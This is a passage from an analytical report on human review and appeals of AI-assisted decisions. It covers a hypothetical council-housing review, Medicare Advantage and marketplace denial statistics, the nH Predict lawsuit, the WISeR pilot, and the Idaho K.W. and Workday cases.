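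The fourth step is meant to limit that drawback. The reviewer has to explain the difference, so he can't simply prefer his own view. If the software recorded a fact he overlooked, he should change his mind.

Most of these experiments used simulated tasks, and they tested the steps separately. They give good reasons to organise a review in this way, but a housing office can't use them to estimate how many wrong refusals such a review would catch.

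### The review in the rehousing case

The tenant writes that the office ignored her medical letter and encloses another copy. A reviewer who has never seen her application receives her form, her original enclosures and her new letter, but nothing the software produced. He finds the medical letter among the original enclosures and notes, "Doctor says she can no longer manage the stairs. Urgent, if the letter is genuine."

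He then opens the software's outputs. The summary doesn't mention the letter, the category is "general enquiry" and the score is 42. The difference between these and his own note has an obvious cause, so he has the score recalculated at 67 and withdraws the refusal. His reply could be brief:

> You were right that we had not considered your medical letter. You sent it with your application, but our software did not record it and the first officer did not open it. I have read it. Your application now has 67 points and counts as urgent from the date you first applied. We are checking whether the same thing happened to other applicants.

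The review would have been harder if the letter had earned only 10 points, for a total of 52. The reviewer might think the tenant's need was urgent but be unable to classify it that way, because an English council must allocate housing according to its published scheme. Unless the scheme gives officers some discretion, he can change the result only by correcting the facts, not by changing the points table. He should say this plainly in his reply, so that she knows to challenge the scheme instead of sending more evidence about her health.

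He might also find a new reason to refuse, for example if the form shows that she moved to the area too recently to qualify. If he first raised this in his final letter, she would have no chance to answer it. In English homelessness reviews, an officer who finds a flaw in the first decision but still intends to refuse must first tell the applicant why and let her respond. The housing office could do the same in every review.

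### The cost of reviewing

Companies object that careful reviews are expensive. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that Colorado never published a quantitative analysis of its rules' costs. That complaint is fair, since nobody can judge whether reviews are commercially reasonable without some idea of the cost. The Chamber also wanted at least a year to comply after the final rules appeared, or failing that, a phased start.

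A rough calculation suggests that the time an AI tool saves can more than cover the time human reviews take. Suppose a housing office makes 4,000 decisions a year and its summary tool saves 23 minutes on each, as the Home Office's tool did when officials reviewed asylum transcripts. The office saves about 1,530 hours. If 8% of applicants ask for a review and each review takes 90 minutes, the 320 reviews take 480 hours. The office would lose the whole saving only if more than about a quarter of its decisions went to review. If that many applicants objected, the office would have a problem with its first decisions, and cutting reviews would only hide it.

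The figures would look worse for a company that rejects 100,000 job applicants a year and saves only a few minutes on each. It could begin each review with a short check for the fault the applicant has identified, such as a qualification missing from the record. If the applicant is right, the company can correct the record and decide again at once. But a company shouldn't use the short check to refuse a full review, because some people can't identify the fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, gives the example of a system that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each candidate's fit from 0 to 100. A rejected candidate would know that her score was low, but not whether the software had transcribed her answers wrongly or had given a low score to an accurate transcript. The reviewer would have to watch the recording to find out, since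 the transcript could contain the error.

Making reviews hard to request is also a poor way for organisations to save money. Fewer people would ask, but those who gave up would not necessarily have the weakest cases.

### Reviewers make mistakes too

Another objection is that people who override software often make things worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations on releasing defendants before trial. When overriding it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. As AI systems improve, the share of useful overrides may well fall.

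This is a strong argument against letting officials override scores on a hunch. It is a weaker argument against reviews, because the judges mostly chose for themselves where to depart from the recommendation. A person who asks for a review usually points to something specific and may have evidence the software never had. A reviewer who counts a medical letter worth 25 points under the office's own rules isn't claiming to judge better than the software.

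When a review depends on judgement, the office can check how consistent its reviewers are by, for example, giving one case in twenty to two reviewers who don't see each other's answers. If they often disagree, the outcome of a review depends partly on who does it, and the office needs clearer criteria or better training.

Reviewers can also lose the ability to work without AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI regularly. The share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have contributed to the fall. Still, an office whose staff normally read summaries should make sure that its reviewers regularly decide some cases from the original documents.

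### Whether AI may help with the review

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft barred automated decision-making technology from assisting in a review. The October draft was more lenient. Mondaq explains that it still barred the technology from performing the review, but allowed tools outside the legal definition of that technology to help if the reviewer used them only to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information.

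Relaxing the rule is practical, since a reviewer may need to search a 300-page file or read a letter in Somali. But it also allows summaries again, and the summary is where the tenant's case went wrong. The draft would not have let the reviewer rely on a summary alone, because he must still consider relevant primary evidence. However, he might read the summary first and then look only at the documents it mentions.

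A second AI model is not a dependable safeguard either. The models that Fox and colleagues tested did little better than chance at noticing omissions. A newer model might do better, but the office should test it on omissions in its own files before relying on it.

AI is safer when the reviewer can easily check its work and when it helps him read more widely without suggesting a conclusion before he has read the papers. It can list every document in the file with its date, so that he can see whether he has opened them all. It can find each mention of "stairs" or flag a scan that it couldn't read. Once he has recorded his own view, it can look for evidence against it.

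AI can also help write the reply if the reviewer writes down his reasons first, as with the original refusal letter. The software can then turn his notes into clear sentences, translate them, or check whether the letter answers every point the tenant made. He should delete any reason that wasn't in his notes, however sensible it sounds.

### From overturned decisions to a repaired tool

A review that corrects one application leaves the fault in place for the next applicant. The ICO's draft tells organisations to monitor the outcomes of their reviews, because regular changes to decisions may point to a fault in the system. To find that fault, the organisation has to record why each reviewer changed a decision. A decision may be overturned because the software lost a document, the first officer misread one, or the applicant supplied new evidence, and only the first of these reasons calls for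 a change to the software.

Suppose the office's 320 reviews produce these results:

| Application | Reviews | Decisions changed | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a scanned letter | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Without one | 260 | 16 | 6% |

The difference between the two rows is more worrying than the overall overturn rate of 12.5%. The office should stop relying on the summaries of applications with scanned letters and find out whether the software is failing to read the scans. It should also reread every refusal that involved a scanned letter, including those where nobody asked for a review. It can't assume that 40% of them are wrong, since people with good grounds are more likely to object.

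Before the supplier's repair goes live, the office should test it on the 24 known failures and on a set of applications that the software handled correctly. A careless repair might make the software find every scanned letter but treat a landlord's letter as medical evidence. Over the months after the repair goes live, the office should check whether the overturn rate for scanned letters falls.

A low overturn rate can mean either that the first decisions were good or that reviewers repeated the bad ones. The office can find out which by occasionally giving reviewers an invented file whose summary omits an important document. Unlike most real cases, such a file has a known right answer. The office should also include some files with accurate summaries, because otherwise a reviewer who reverses everything would get a perfect score. If reviewers miss the omission in half the files, a 2% overturn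 rate is very weak evidence that the original decisions were good.

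## What do appeals against health insurance denials show?

American health insurers have to report how often patients appeal and how often those appeals succeed, so this section can use real figures instead of invented ones like those in the housing office example. Insurers also make AI-influenced decisions on a large scale. Software may sort or assess a request for treatment, but insurers generally say that a clinician makes any decision to refuse care on medical grounds.

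In 2024, insurers changed about four-fifths of the refusals that people appealed in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public Medicare programme. This figure covers only appealed refusals, so it doesn't show what share of all refusals were wrong.

### Where AI enters a request for treatment

Under prior authorisation, an insurer pays for a treatment only if it has approved it in advance. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that 99% of Medicare Advantage members need it for some services, mostly expensive ones such as hospital stays, nursing facility stays and chemotherapy. The doctor's office sends the request with supporting records, and the insurer checks whether the treatment is medically necessary. Since January 2026 Medicare Advantage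 insurers have had seven days to answer a standard request, down from 14.

Software can check whether the records contain the evidence that the coverage rules require, approve simple requests, and pass the rest to a nurse or doctor. That clinician may start from the software's assessment of the file, as the housing officer did, and miss any evidence it left out. Software can also predict how long a patient will need care. Mondaq (2026) cites industry research that found 84% of surveyed insurers reported using AI or machine learning for tasks such as prior authorisation and fraud detection.

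### From the insurer to an independent reviewer

A patient normally appeals to the insurer first and then to an independent reviewer. Deadlines depend on the type of insurance. Marketplace plans are policies that people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act, often through the federal website HealthCare.gov.

| Stage | Medicare Advantage, before treatment | Marketplace plan |
|---|---|---|
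| Appeal to the insurer | Patient has 65 days; insurer answers within 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent | Patient has 180 days; insurer answers within 30 days before treatment, 60 days after it, or 72 hours if urgent |
| Independent review | Insurer must forward the case if it still refuses; reviewer answers within 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent | Patient has four months to ask; reviewer answers within 45 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
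| Further appeal | Administrative law judge, then the Medicare Appeals Council, then a federal court | Usually a court |

Medicare Advantage patients who lose their first appeal get an independent review automatically, but marketplace patients have to request one, and few do. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counted at least 5,881 requests for independent review, about 4% of the appeals that insurers had rejected.

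Appeals are faster for patients in nursing facilities, but the patients have much less time to file them. The insurer must give notice at least two days before it stops paying. The patient has until noon on the day before coverage ends to appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that reviews such cases for Medicare. Someone recovering from a stroke may therefore have about a day to find out why the insurer thinks she can go home and to ask for a review.

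### Why an 80% overturn rate doesn't mean that 80% of denials are wrong

The two KFF analyses give these results for 2024:

| | Medicare Advantage: requests for prior authorisation | Marketplace: claims for treatment within the plan's network |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 4.1 million (7.7% of requests) | About 85 million (19% of claims) |
| Share of denials appealed | 11.5% | 0.3% |
| Share of appeals that changed the decision | 80.7%, in full or in part | About 37% |
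| Share of all denials changed on appeal | About 9% | About 0.1% |

The marketplace overturn rate comes from KFF's counts, in which insurers upheld 165,863 of 262,982 appealed denials, or 63%. KFF gives the share as 66%, but the difference hardly matters because so few people appeal.

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, and patients appeal 100 of the denials and win 80. The overturn rate is 80%, but nobody has tested the other 900 denials. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 8%, if those 900 were all right, to 98%, if they were all wrong. Neither extreme is likely, but the appeals can't narrow the range. People with good grounds are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the untested denials is probably below 80%.

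Even the 8% needs careful interpretation, because an insurer can overturn a denial that was reasonable at the time. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked the necessary documents. The patient still waited longer for treatment, but the remedy might be to improve the request form rather than the review.

A random sample gives a better estimate of how many denials are wrong than appeals do. The inspector general of the US health department checked 250 prior authorisation denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019, and estimated in 2022 that 13% of such denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. If that rate still held in 2024, more than 500,000 denials that year would have been wrong, but appeals changed only about 380,000.

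The 13% is far below the overturn rates that the same office found earlier. Becker's Payer Issues' *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* reports a 2018 finding that "75% of denied prior authorization requests were overturned on appeal". The 75% covers only denials that someone appealed, not all denials.

The marketplace figures differ again because they cover claims for treatment that patients have already had, and leave out claims that an insurer first refused and then paid after resubmission. Of the reasons insurers gave for denials, only 5% concerned medical necessity, while 25% were administrative, such as missing information or a duplicate claim, and 36% were listed as "other". Most of these denials probably involved no clinical judgement, so the lower overturn rate doesn't show that marketplace insurers have better doctors.

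Denial rates are also hard to compare because some insurers receive far more requests per member than others. UnitedHealth Group denied 12.8% of Medicare Advantage requests, the highest rate among the large insurers, while Elevance Health denied 4.2%. But UnitedHealth received about one request per member and Elevance about three, so both issued roughly 13 denials per 100 members. Centene's denial rate was similar to UnitedHealth's, but it received nearly three times as many requests per member and issued about 36 denials per 100 members. It changed 95.5% of the decisions that people appealed.

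None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. Medicare Advantage insurers report totals for each contract, which don't show what treatment a patient wanted or whether software influenced the decision. The type of treatment can make a large difference to how often appeals succeed. In traditional Medicare in 2022, appeals succeeded 64% of the time for medical equipment and related supplies, but only 22% of the time for certain hospital outpatient services. To measure the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare similar requests that the same insurer handled with and without it.

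### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility by comparing her with similar past patients. Relatives of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in 2023. One of the patients was Gene Lokken, a Wisconsin man who had broken his leg and ankle.

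In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), Lokken's estate and seven other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off care. They also allege that the company set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. According to the complaint, when patients and doctors asked for the program's reports, employees refused on the grounds that the information was proprietary.

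UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning tool that helps staff prepare for a patient's return home. According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't refuse it. They pass doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who decide without relying on the program. Coordinators have not used nH Predict for prior authorisation since May 2023.

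The company also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to check whether a patient still needs to be in the facility, though they can set other dates. The program could therefore affect the outcome even if no medical director ever looked at its prediction. If it predicts that a patient will leave on day 14, a coordinator may check her on day 13 instead of day 20, and any check can lead to a refusal. The court has not decided whether this happened.

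The complaint also contains the best-known figure in the case, a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. The plaintiffs say, "upon information and belief", that internal appeals or administrative law judges reverse more than 90% of denials. The phrase means they believe this but don't claim to know it first-hand. They cite no source for it. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegation.

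The 90% figure, if correct, is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, not the share of all denials that were wrong. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those figures, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals and probably two reversals, and the other 998 would not be tested on appeal. The 0.2% figure is also doubtful, because it comes from an earlier KFF study of marketplace plans, and Medicare Advantage members appeal far more often.

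In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims concern UnitedHealth's contracts with its members. Its plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the court will consider whether they did. The court may therefore determine who made the decisions without ruling on whether the patients needed more care or how accurate nH Predict is.

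In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs its documents analysing or discussing nH Predict, including those about whether it designed the program to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also hand over pay and performance records for the staff who make recommendations about this care, and documents from its internal AI review board. Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* adds that the company must name the medical directors and coordinators involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class.

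UnitedHealth doesn't have to produce the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the program. The court judged them irrelevant to the contract claims, so it didn't need to consider closed disclosure. This may not hurt the plaintiffs much, because a training manual that tells staff to follow the predicted date would be better evidence of a broken promise than the formula that produced the date.

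The order also mentions an October 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase suggests that the software may have contributed, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures when it took over managing these cases in July 2019, so the software's share of the increase can't be determined from these figures.

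No court has yet ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts or certified the case as a class action. At a hearing on 1 September 2026, the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs had objected to a new "filed-rate" defence, which broadly means that customers can't sue over prices that a company has filed with its regulator. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) had given the plaintiffs until 31 December to request class certification and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. The trial may come later, because the court asked both sides at the September hearing to propose extensions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

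### Medicare's experiment in six states

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has required prior authorisation for few services. On 1 January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six technology companies, one per state, review requests for services such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

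The government has good reason to check some of these bills. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites KFF figures that average spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024.

CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, explains in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that contractors may use AI but a clinician must review every refusal. A contractor normally has three days to decide, or two if delay could seriously endanger the patient. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with another clinician.

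A formal appeal is harder to get. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), it is available only after the provider has performed the service and submitted a claim. The doctor must first warn the patient that Medicare may not cover the service. A patient who can't risk the bill will go without the treatment and so have no denied claim to appeal.

Contractors earn a share of the money Medicare saves. Mondaq puts the share at up to 20%, while HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against WISeR, puts it at up to 25% in *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*. The newsletter also says CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

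CMS has tried to counter that incentive. Under its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a contractor receives only one payment per patient for a given service, and loses it if a resubmission or appeal reverses the refusal. The contractor also bears the cost of handling resubmissions, and CMS can cut its pay if audits find inaccurate decisions. But most of these penalties depend on somebody objecting. If a contractor wrongly refuses 100 requests, and resubmissions reverse 50 of those refusals and appeals reverse five more, it can keep its payments for the other 45 unless an audit finds the mistakes.

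EFF asked for records about the pilot in January 2026 and sued CMS on 25 March after receiving no answer. The lawsuit seeks information and does not ask the court to stop WISeR. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026), who writes for EFF, says the approximately 1,000 pages obtained through the lawsuit show widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of harm to patients.

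CMS's own letters give these criticisms more weight. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that between January and March the agency confronted four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and denial patterns it questioned. But the letters also show that CMS was watching the contractors, and they cover only the first three months, when a new system is likely to perform worst.

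Early figures from Texas suggest that physician review greatly increases approvals. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* relays a Washington Post report that contractors there initially approved 62% of requests, and that approvals rose to 84% after a physician review. That means 22 of every 38 requests not approved at first were approved later. If the review came before any refusal reached the patient's doctor, the clinician rule was working as CMS intended, but if it came afterwards, many patients had to wait for care that Medicare covered.

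The pilot has also reduced treatment. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country. Between January and June, use of epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and use of the other services fell by 19.5%. The researchers could not tell whether patients had lost wasteful or necessary care. Some of the fall may come from doctors who never submitted a request, and a count of denials would not include those cases.

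This comparison can't show whether AI caused the fall either, because the six states gained prior authorisation and new software at the same time. A better test would have some contractors review requests without AI.

In a June 2026 letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), 31 House Democrats asked CMS for each state's approval, denial and appeal rates. Appeal rates would be useful only alongside the number of patients who gave up after a denial and never had the treatment.

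### State laws on clinicians' judgement

Several states have passed laws to stop insurers from leaving refusals to software. Mondaq describes a number of approaches:

| State | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Arizona | Clinical staff must individually review every denial of prior authorisation, and medical directors must use independent medical judgement |
| Maryland and Nebraska | Insurers may not deny, delay or modify care based solely on AI or an automated algorithm |
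| Indiana | Insurers may not use automation to reduce a claim to a cheaper billing code on grounds of medical necessity unless a person reviews the medical record |

California, Illinois and Nevada also require human involvement in these decisions. Arizona's law is unusual because it bars medical directors from relying solely on recommendations "from any other source". This sensibly covers recommendations from nurses as well as computers, since a tired doctor can approve either without thinking.

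However, independent judgement is hard to prove. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. A regulator could recognise a case that extreme from the timing alone, but it would have more trouble with a doctor who spent five minutes reading an AI summary and agreed with it. Indiana's requirement is narrower but easier to check, because an access log can show whether anyone opened the medical record.

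These laws also leave out many patients. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans or the health plans that employers fund themselves, and WISeR is a federal programme. A patient in Arizona whose steroid injection goes through WISeR therefore has to rely on CMS's rule that a clinician reviews each refusal, not on the stricter state law.

### Patients who use AI to appeal

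Patients can also use AI chatbots to turn a denial letter, the plan's coverage rules and their own records into a draft appeal within minutes. This could help someone who has only a day to contest the end of her nursing care. Semuels (2026), in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*, presents this as a way for patients to fight back against insurers that use AI themselves.

There seem to be no reliable figures on how many patients use chatbots to appeal denials or how often they win. People appealed 11.7% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024, so chatbots had not visibly increased appeals by then. But those figures are too old to show the effect of the tools patients have now.

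Writing the letter is only one obstacle to an appeal, and a drafting tool won't help people who think the denial is final. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Among people with marketplace plans, only 34% knew about this right.

AI could even widen the gap between those who appeal and those who don't, if it mainly helps confident people write better letters. A patient with dementia is unlikely to ask a chatbot about her coverage. The gap would probably narrow more if doctors' offices and nursing facilities, which already have the records, used AI to draft an appeal whenever a patient had a good case. Someone would still need to check each draft against those records, because an invented symptom or study would give the insurer a reason to doubt the rest.

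If AI does lead to more appeals, the overturn rate may fall even though more patients get their care. For example, if appeals rose from 100 to 300 for every 1,000 denials, and successful appeals rose from 80 to 180, the overturn rate would drop from 80% to 60%, but 100 more patients would have their denials overturned. An insurer could present the lower rate as proof that its decisions had improved, even if they had not changed.

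## Where can a person go when the organisation refuses?

A Medicare Advantage insurer that still refuses to cover treatment after an appeal must forward the case to an independent reviewer. The housing office has no such duty, so if its own reviewer also turns the tenant down, she has to choose an outside body herself. Most of the bodies she can go to can't put her on the urgent list.

These are the main routes in England:

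| Route | Who may use it | Cost | Time limit | Can it see protected material? | Can it change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection regulator (ICO) | Anyone with a complaint about their own data, after complaining to the organisation | Free | ICO asks for complaints within about three months of the organisation's last full reply | Yes, it can demand it | No, but it can order the organisation to obey data protection law |
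| Ombudsman for councils | People harmed by a council's mistakes, normally after complaining to the council | Free | 12 months from learning of the problem | Yes | No, but councils nearly always follow its recommendations |
| Merits appeal, such as a benefits tribunal | People to whom the law gives a right of appeal | Free for benefits | Usually one month for benefits | It can order disclosure, but both sides normally see the material | Yes |
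| Judicial review | People affected by a public body's decision who have no other adequate remedy | Court fees, lawyers and the risk of paying the other side's costs, though legal aid may help | Promptly, and within three months | Sometimes | It usually cancels the decision and sends it back |
| Discrimination claim | People whom a practice puts at an unlawful disadvantage | Court fees and possibly the other side's costs | Six months for housing and services | It can order disclosure and restrict who sees the material | Rarely; compensation is more usual |
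| Group action | People with the same kind of claim | A charity, law firm or investor often pays | Same as for the individual claim | Same, with more money for experts | Rarely in one person's case, but it can change the system |

Under the EU's AI Act, a person can also complain to a market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act's product rules. BEUC, the consumer group, recommends first asking for an explanation under Article 86, then complaining under Article 85 if the explanation suggests a breach, such as missing human oversight. Until the high-risk rules apply, there will be few breaches to report. Even once they do, the authority's job will be to correct the system, and it will have no power to reconsider anyone's application.

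### A finding of breach and a new decision

If the tenant complains to the ICO, it may conclude that the officer's involvement was not meaningful and that the office broke the rules on automated decisions. The ICO can tell the office to follow those rules in future, but the refusal stands until the office withdraws it or a court overturns it. In the case of CK, the Austrian phone customer, the regulator sided with her early on, but she was still in court years later over an explanation.

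In a merits appeal, the AI may never come up. Suppose a disabled man is refused a benefit because an AI summary left out his consultant's report. He sends the report to the tribunal, which reads it and awards the benefit without having to find out why the summary was wrong. He gets his money sooner that way, but the software will go on leaving reports out of its summaries.

The tenant can't use this route, because English law gives no merits appeal against a decision about priority for council housing. After the internal review, her main options are the ombudsman and judicial review. The ombudsman could find the office at fault for ignoring her letter and recommend that it make a fresh decision, restore her original place in the queue and pay her a modest sum, but it would not itself decide whether her case is urgent.

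In judicial review, she would argue that the office failed to consider relevant evidence. An access log showing that nobody opened the medical letter would make this a strong claim. But English courts must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the mistake. With a corrected score of 67, she would easily avoid that refusal. If the letter earned her only 10 points, for a total of 52, she could prove the mistake and still be refused a remedy.

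### Disability budgets in Idaho

*K.W. v. Armstrong* involved about 3,600 adults in Idaho with developmental disabilities. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, pays for support that lets these adults live outside institutions. An assessor visited each person and completed a form, and software turned the answers into an annual budget. The *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho shows how the software calculated one woman's budget. The budget began at $24,476.75, fell by $3,190.68 because of her age and rose by $8,881.87 because of her living situation. A state employee then approved or rejected her plan for spending the money, but the plan had to fit the budget.

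Sixteen people sued on behalf of everyone in the programme after the state cut budgets in 2011. Benefits of this kind count as property under the US Constitution, so a state can't reduce them without a fair procedure. This meant the plaintiffs could challenge the procedure without proving what any one budget should have been. The court weighed what people stood to lose, the risk of mistakes under the existing procedure, and the cost of a better one.

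The state at first withheld its formula as a trade secret but had to reveal it early in the case, according to *ACLU Seeks Statewide Due Process Protections for Adults with Developmental Disabilities*, an article by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents the claimants. Most of the damaging evidence came from state employees, whom the claimants' lawyers questioned under oath. The state had started with 3,512 records for building the tool, but its statistical software could use only 733. One record gave a participant a budget of $24 million. Employees estimated that the tool set budgets too low for 10% to 15% of participants, and the state had never checked the actual number.

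The appeal process could not make up for this. Employees used to reconsider budgets by hand and raised 62% of those they reconsidered, but the state had abolished that step. A hearing officer could send a case back but could not change a budget. Participants also couldn't use their own scored assessment booklets at the hearing, because the publisher feared that copying would reduce its sales and help people prepare for the test. The judge thought a protective order that gave access only to the scoring pages and worksheets would remove most of that risk.

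In March 2016 the court held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits. It told the state to work with the claimants to improve the tool and to test it regularly. The state also had to write down its standard for higher budgets, give reasons when it refused one, and ensure each participant had a competent helper for an appeal. Until a new system is ready, the settlement that followed keeps each person's budget at its highest level since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. Medicaid also pays trained helpers.

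Getting the new system has been much harder. U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) recounts that the state missed a June 2022 deadline. The publisher of the replacement assessment refused to let participants see the user's manual. The court sided with the participants, the publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to restart its search for a replacement. In March 2025 the court held the state in contempt and ordered it to pay a year of the claimants' legal costs for monitoring the settlement. ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the group's page on the case, reported in November 2025 that there was still no fair new system.

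The frozen budgets therefore helped the participants more than the promise of a better tool. Idaho could also have avoided part of the delay by settling who may read the manual before choosing the assessment. The ACLU of Idaho reports that 20 states and the District of Columbia use that assessment, so other states may face the same dispute.

### Job applicants against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

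Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if employers delegate to it a task they have traditionally done themselves, such as rejecting candidates. She had asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screened out everyone from historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they would not be discriminating intentionally. If the vendor wasn't liable either, it seemed that nobody would be. Under the ruling, a vendor can't always escape a claim by arguing that the employer made the final choice.

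The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let Mobley argue disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent. He has to prove that employers delegated screening to Workday and that its tools caused the disparity. His early evidence was little more than his own rejections and their timing. That was enough for the case to proceed, because a court deciding whether to dismiss a claim assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true.

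Workday had better evidence than the applicants. In July 2025 the court required the company to identify customers that used HiredScore, a set of AI features it had acquired, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Applicants could hardly have compiled that list themselves. Boursorama's news report *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* relays experts' view that such lawsuits are rare partly because many candidates don't know that employers use AI.

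In June 2026 the judge let most of an expanded complaint against Workday proceed. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, the complaint includes a claim that the company's software penalises gaps in employment, which may reflect illness or disability. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers control their own hiring.

The claimants have since asked to represent potentially millions of applicants. In Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, lawyers who defend employers describe the claimants' statistics, in which the rejection rate differs from the expected rate by more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women. Chance can't plausibly explain these differences, but the figures don't show how large they are in percentage points, or whether the software or the recruiters caused them. If two groups each made a million applications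 and employers rejected about 90% of them, a difference of less than one percentage point between the groups would amount to 18 standard deviations.

Workday replied on 10 November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its two filings. Workday says that only 112 of the employers at issue had switched on a challenged feature, while nearly 500 had not, and that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from both groups. That is a good reason not to treat a rejection as proof of AI screening, but it is a weaker answer to the statistics. Comparing the racial gap at the 112 employers with the gap at the others would be a much better test, provided the jobs and applicants were similar.

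More than 15,000 people have joined a separate group claim for age discrimination, which Workday wants the judge to break up. Workday says the data it handed over contain no ages, so the claimants' expert did not analyse age. The claimants could perhaps estimate ages from graduation years, since Mobley's CV shows he graduated in 1995. If Workday succeeds, people who joined could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), but few would find it worth the expense.

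The judge will hear both disputes on 9 March 2027. No applicant has received a remedy, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. Claimants in other cases may lose before a court reaches that question. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) discusses two recent decisions which show that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without the court deciding whether the employer used AI.

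### Cheap outside review for social media users

The EU already runs a cheaper system on a large scale, for people whose posts or accounts a platform has removed or restricted. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the platform to give reasons and state whether it used automation. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform can't decide the complaint by automation alone. Small companies are mostly exempt.

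A dissatisfied user can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide. It can charge the user no more than a nominal fee, and if the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. A user who loses doesn't have to pay the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. Both sides can still go to court.

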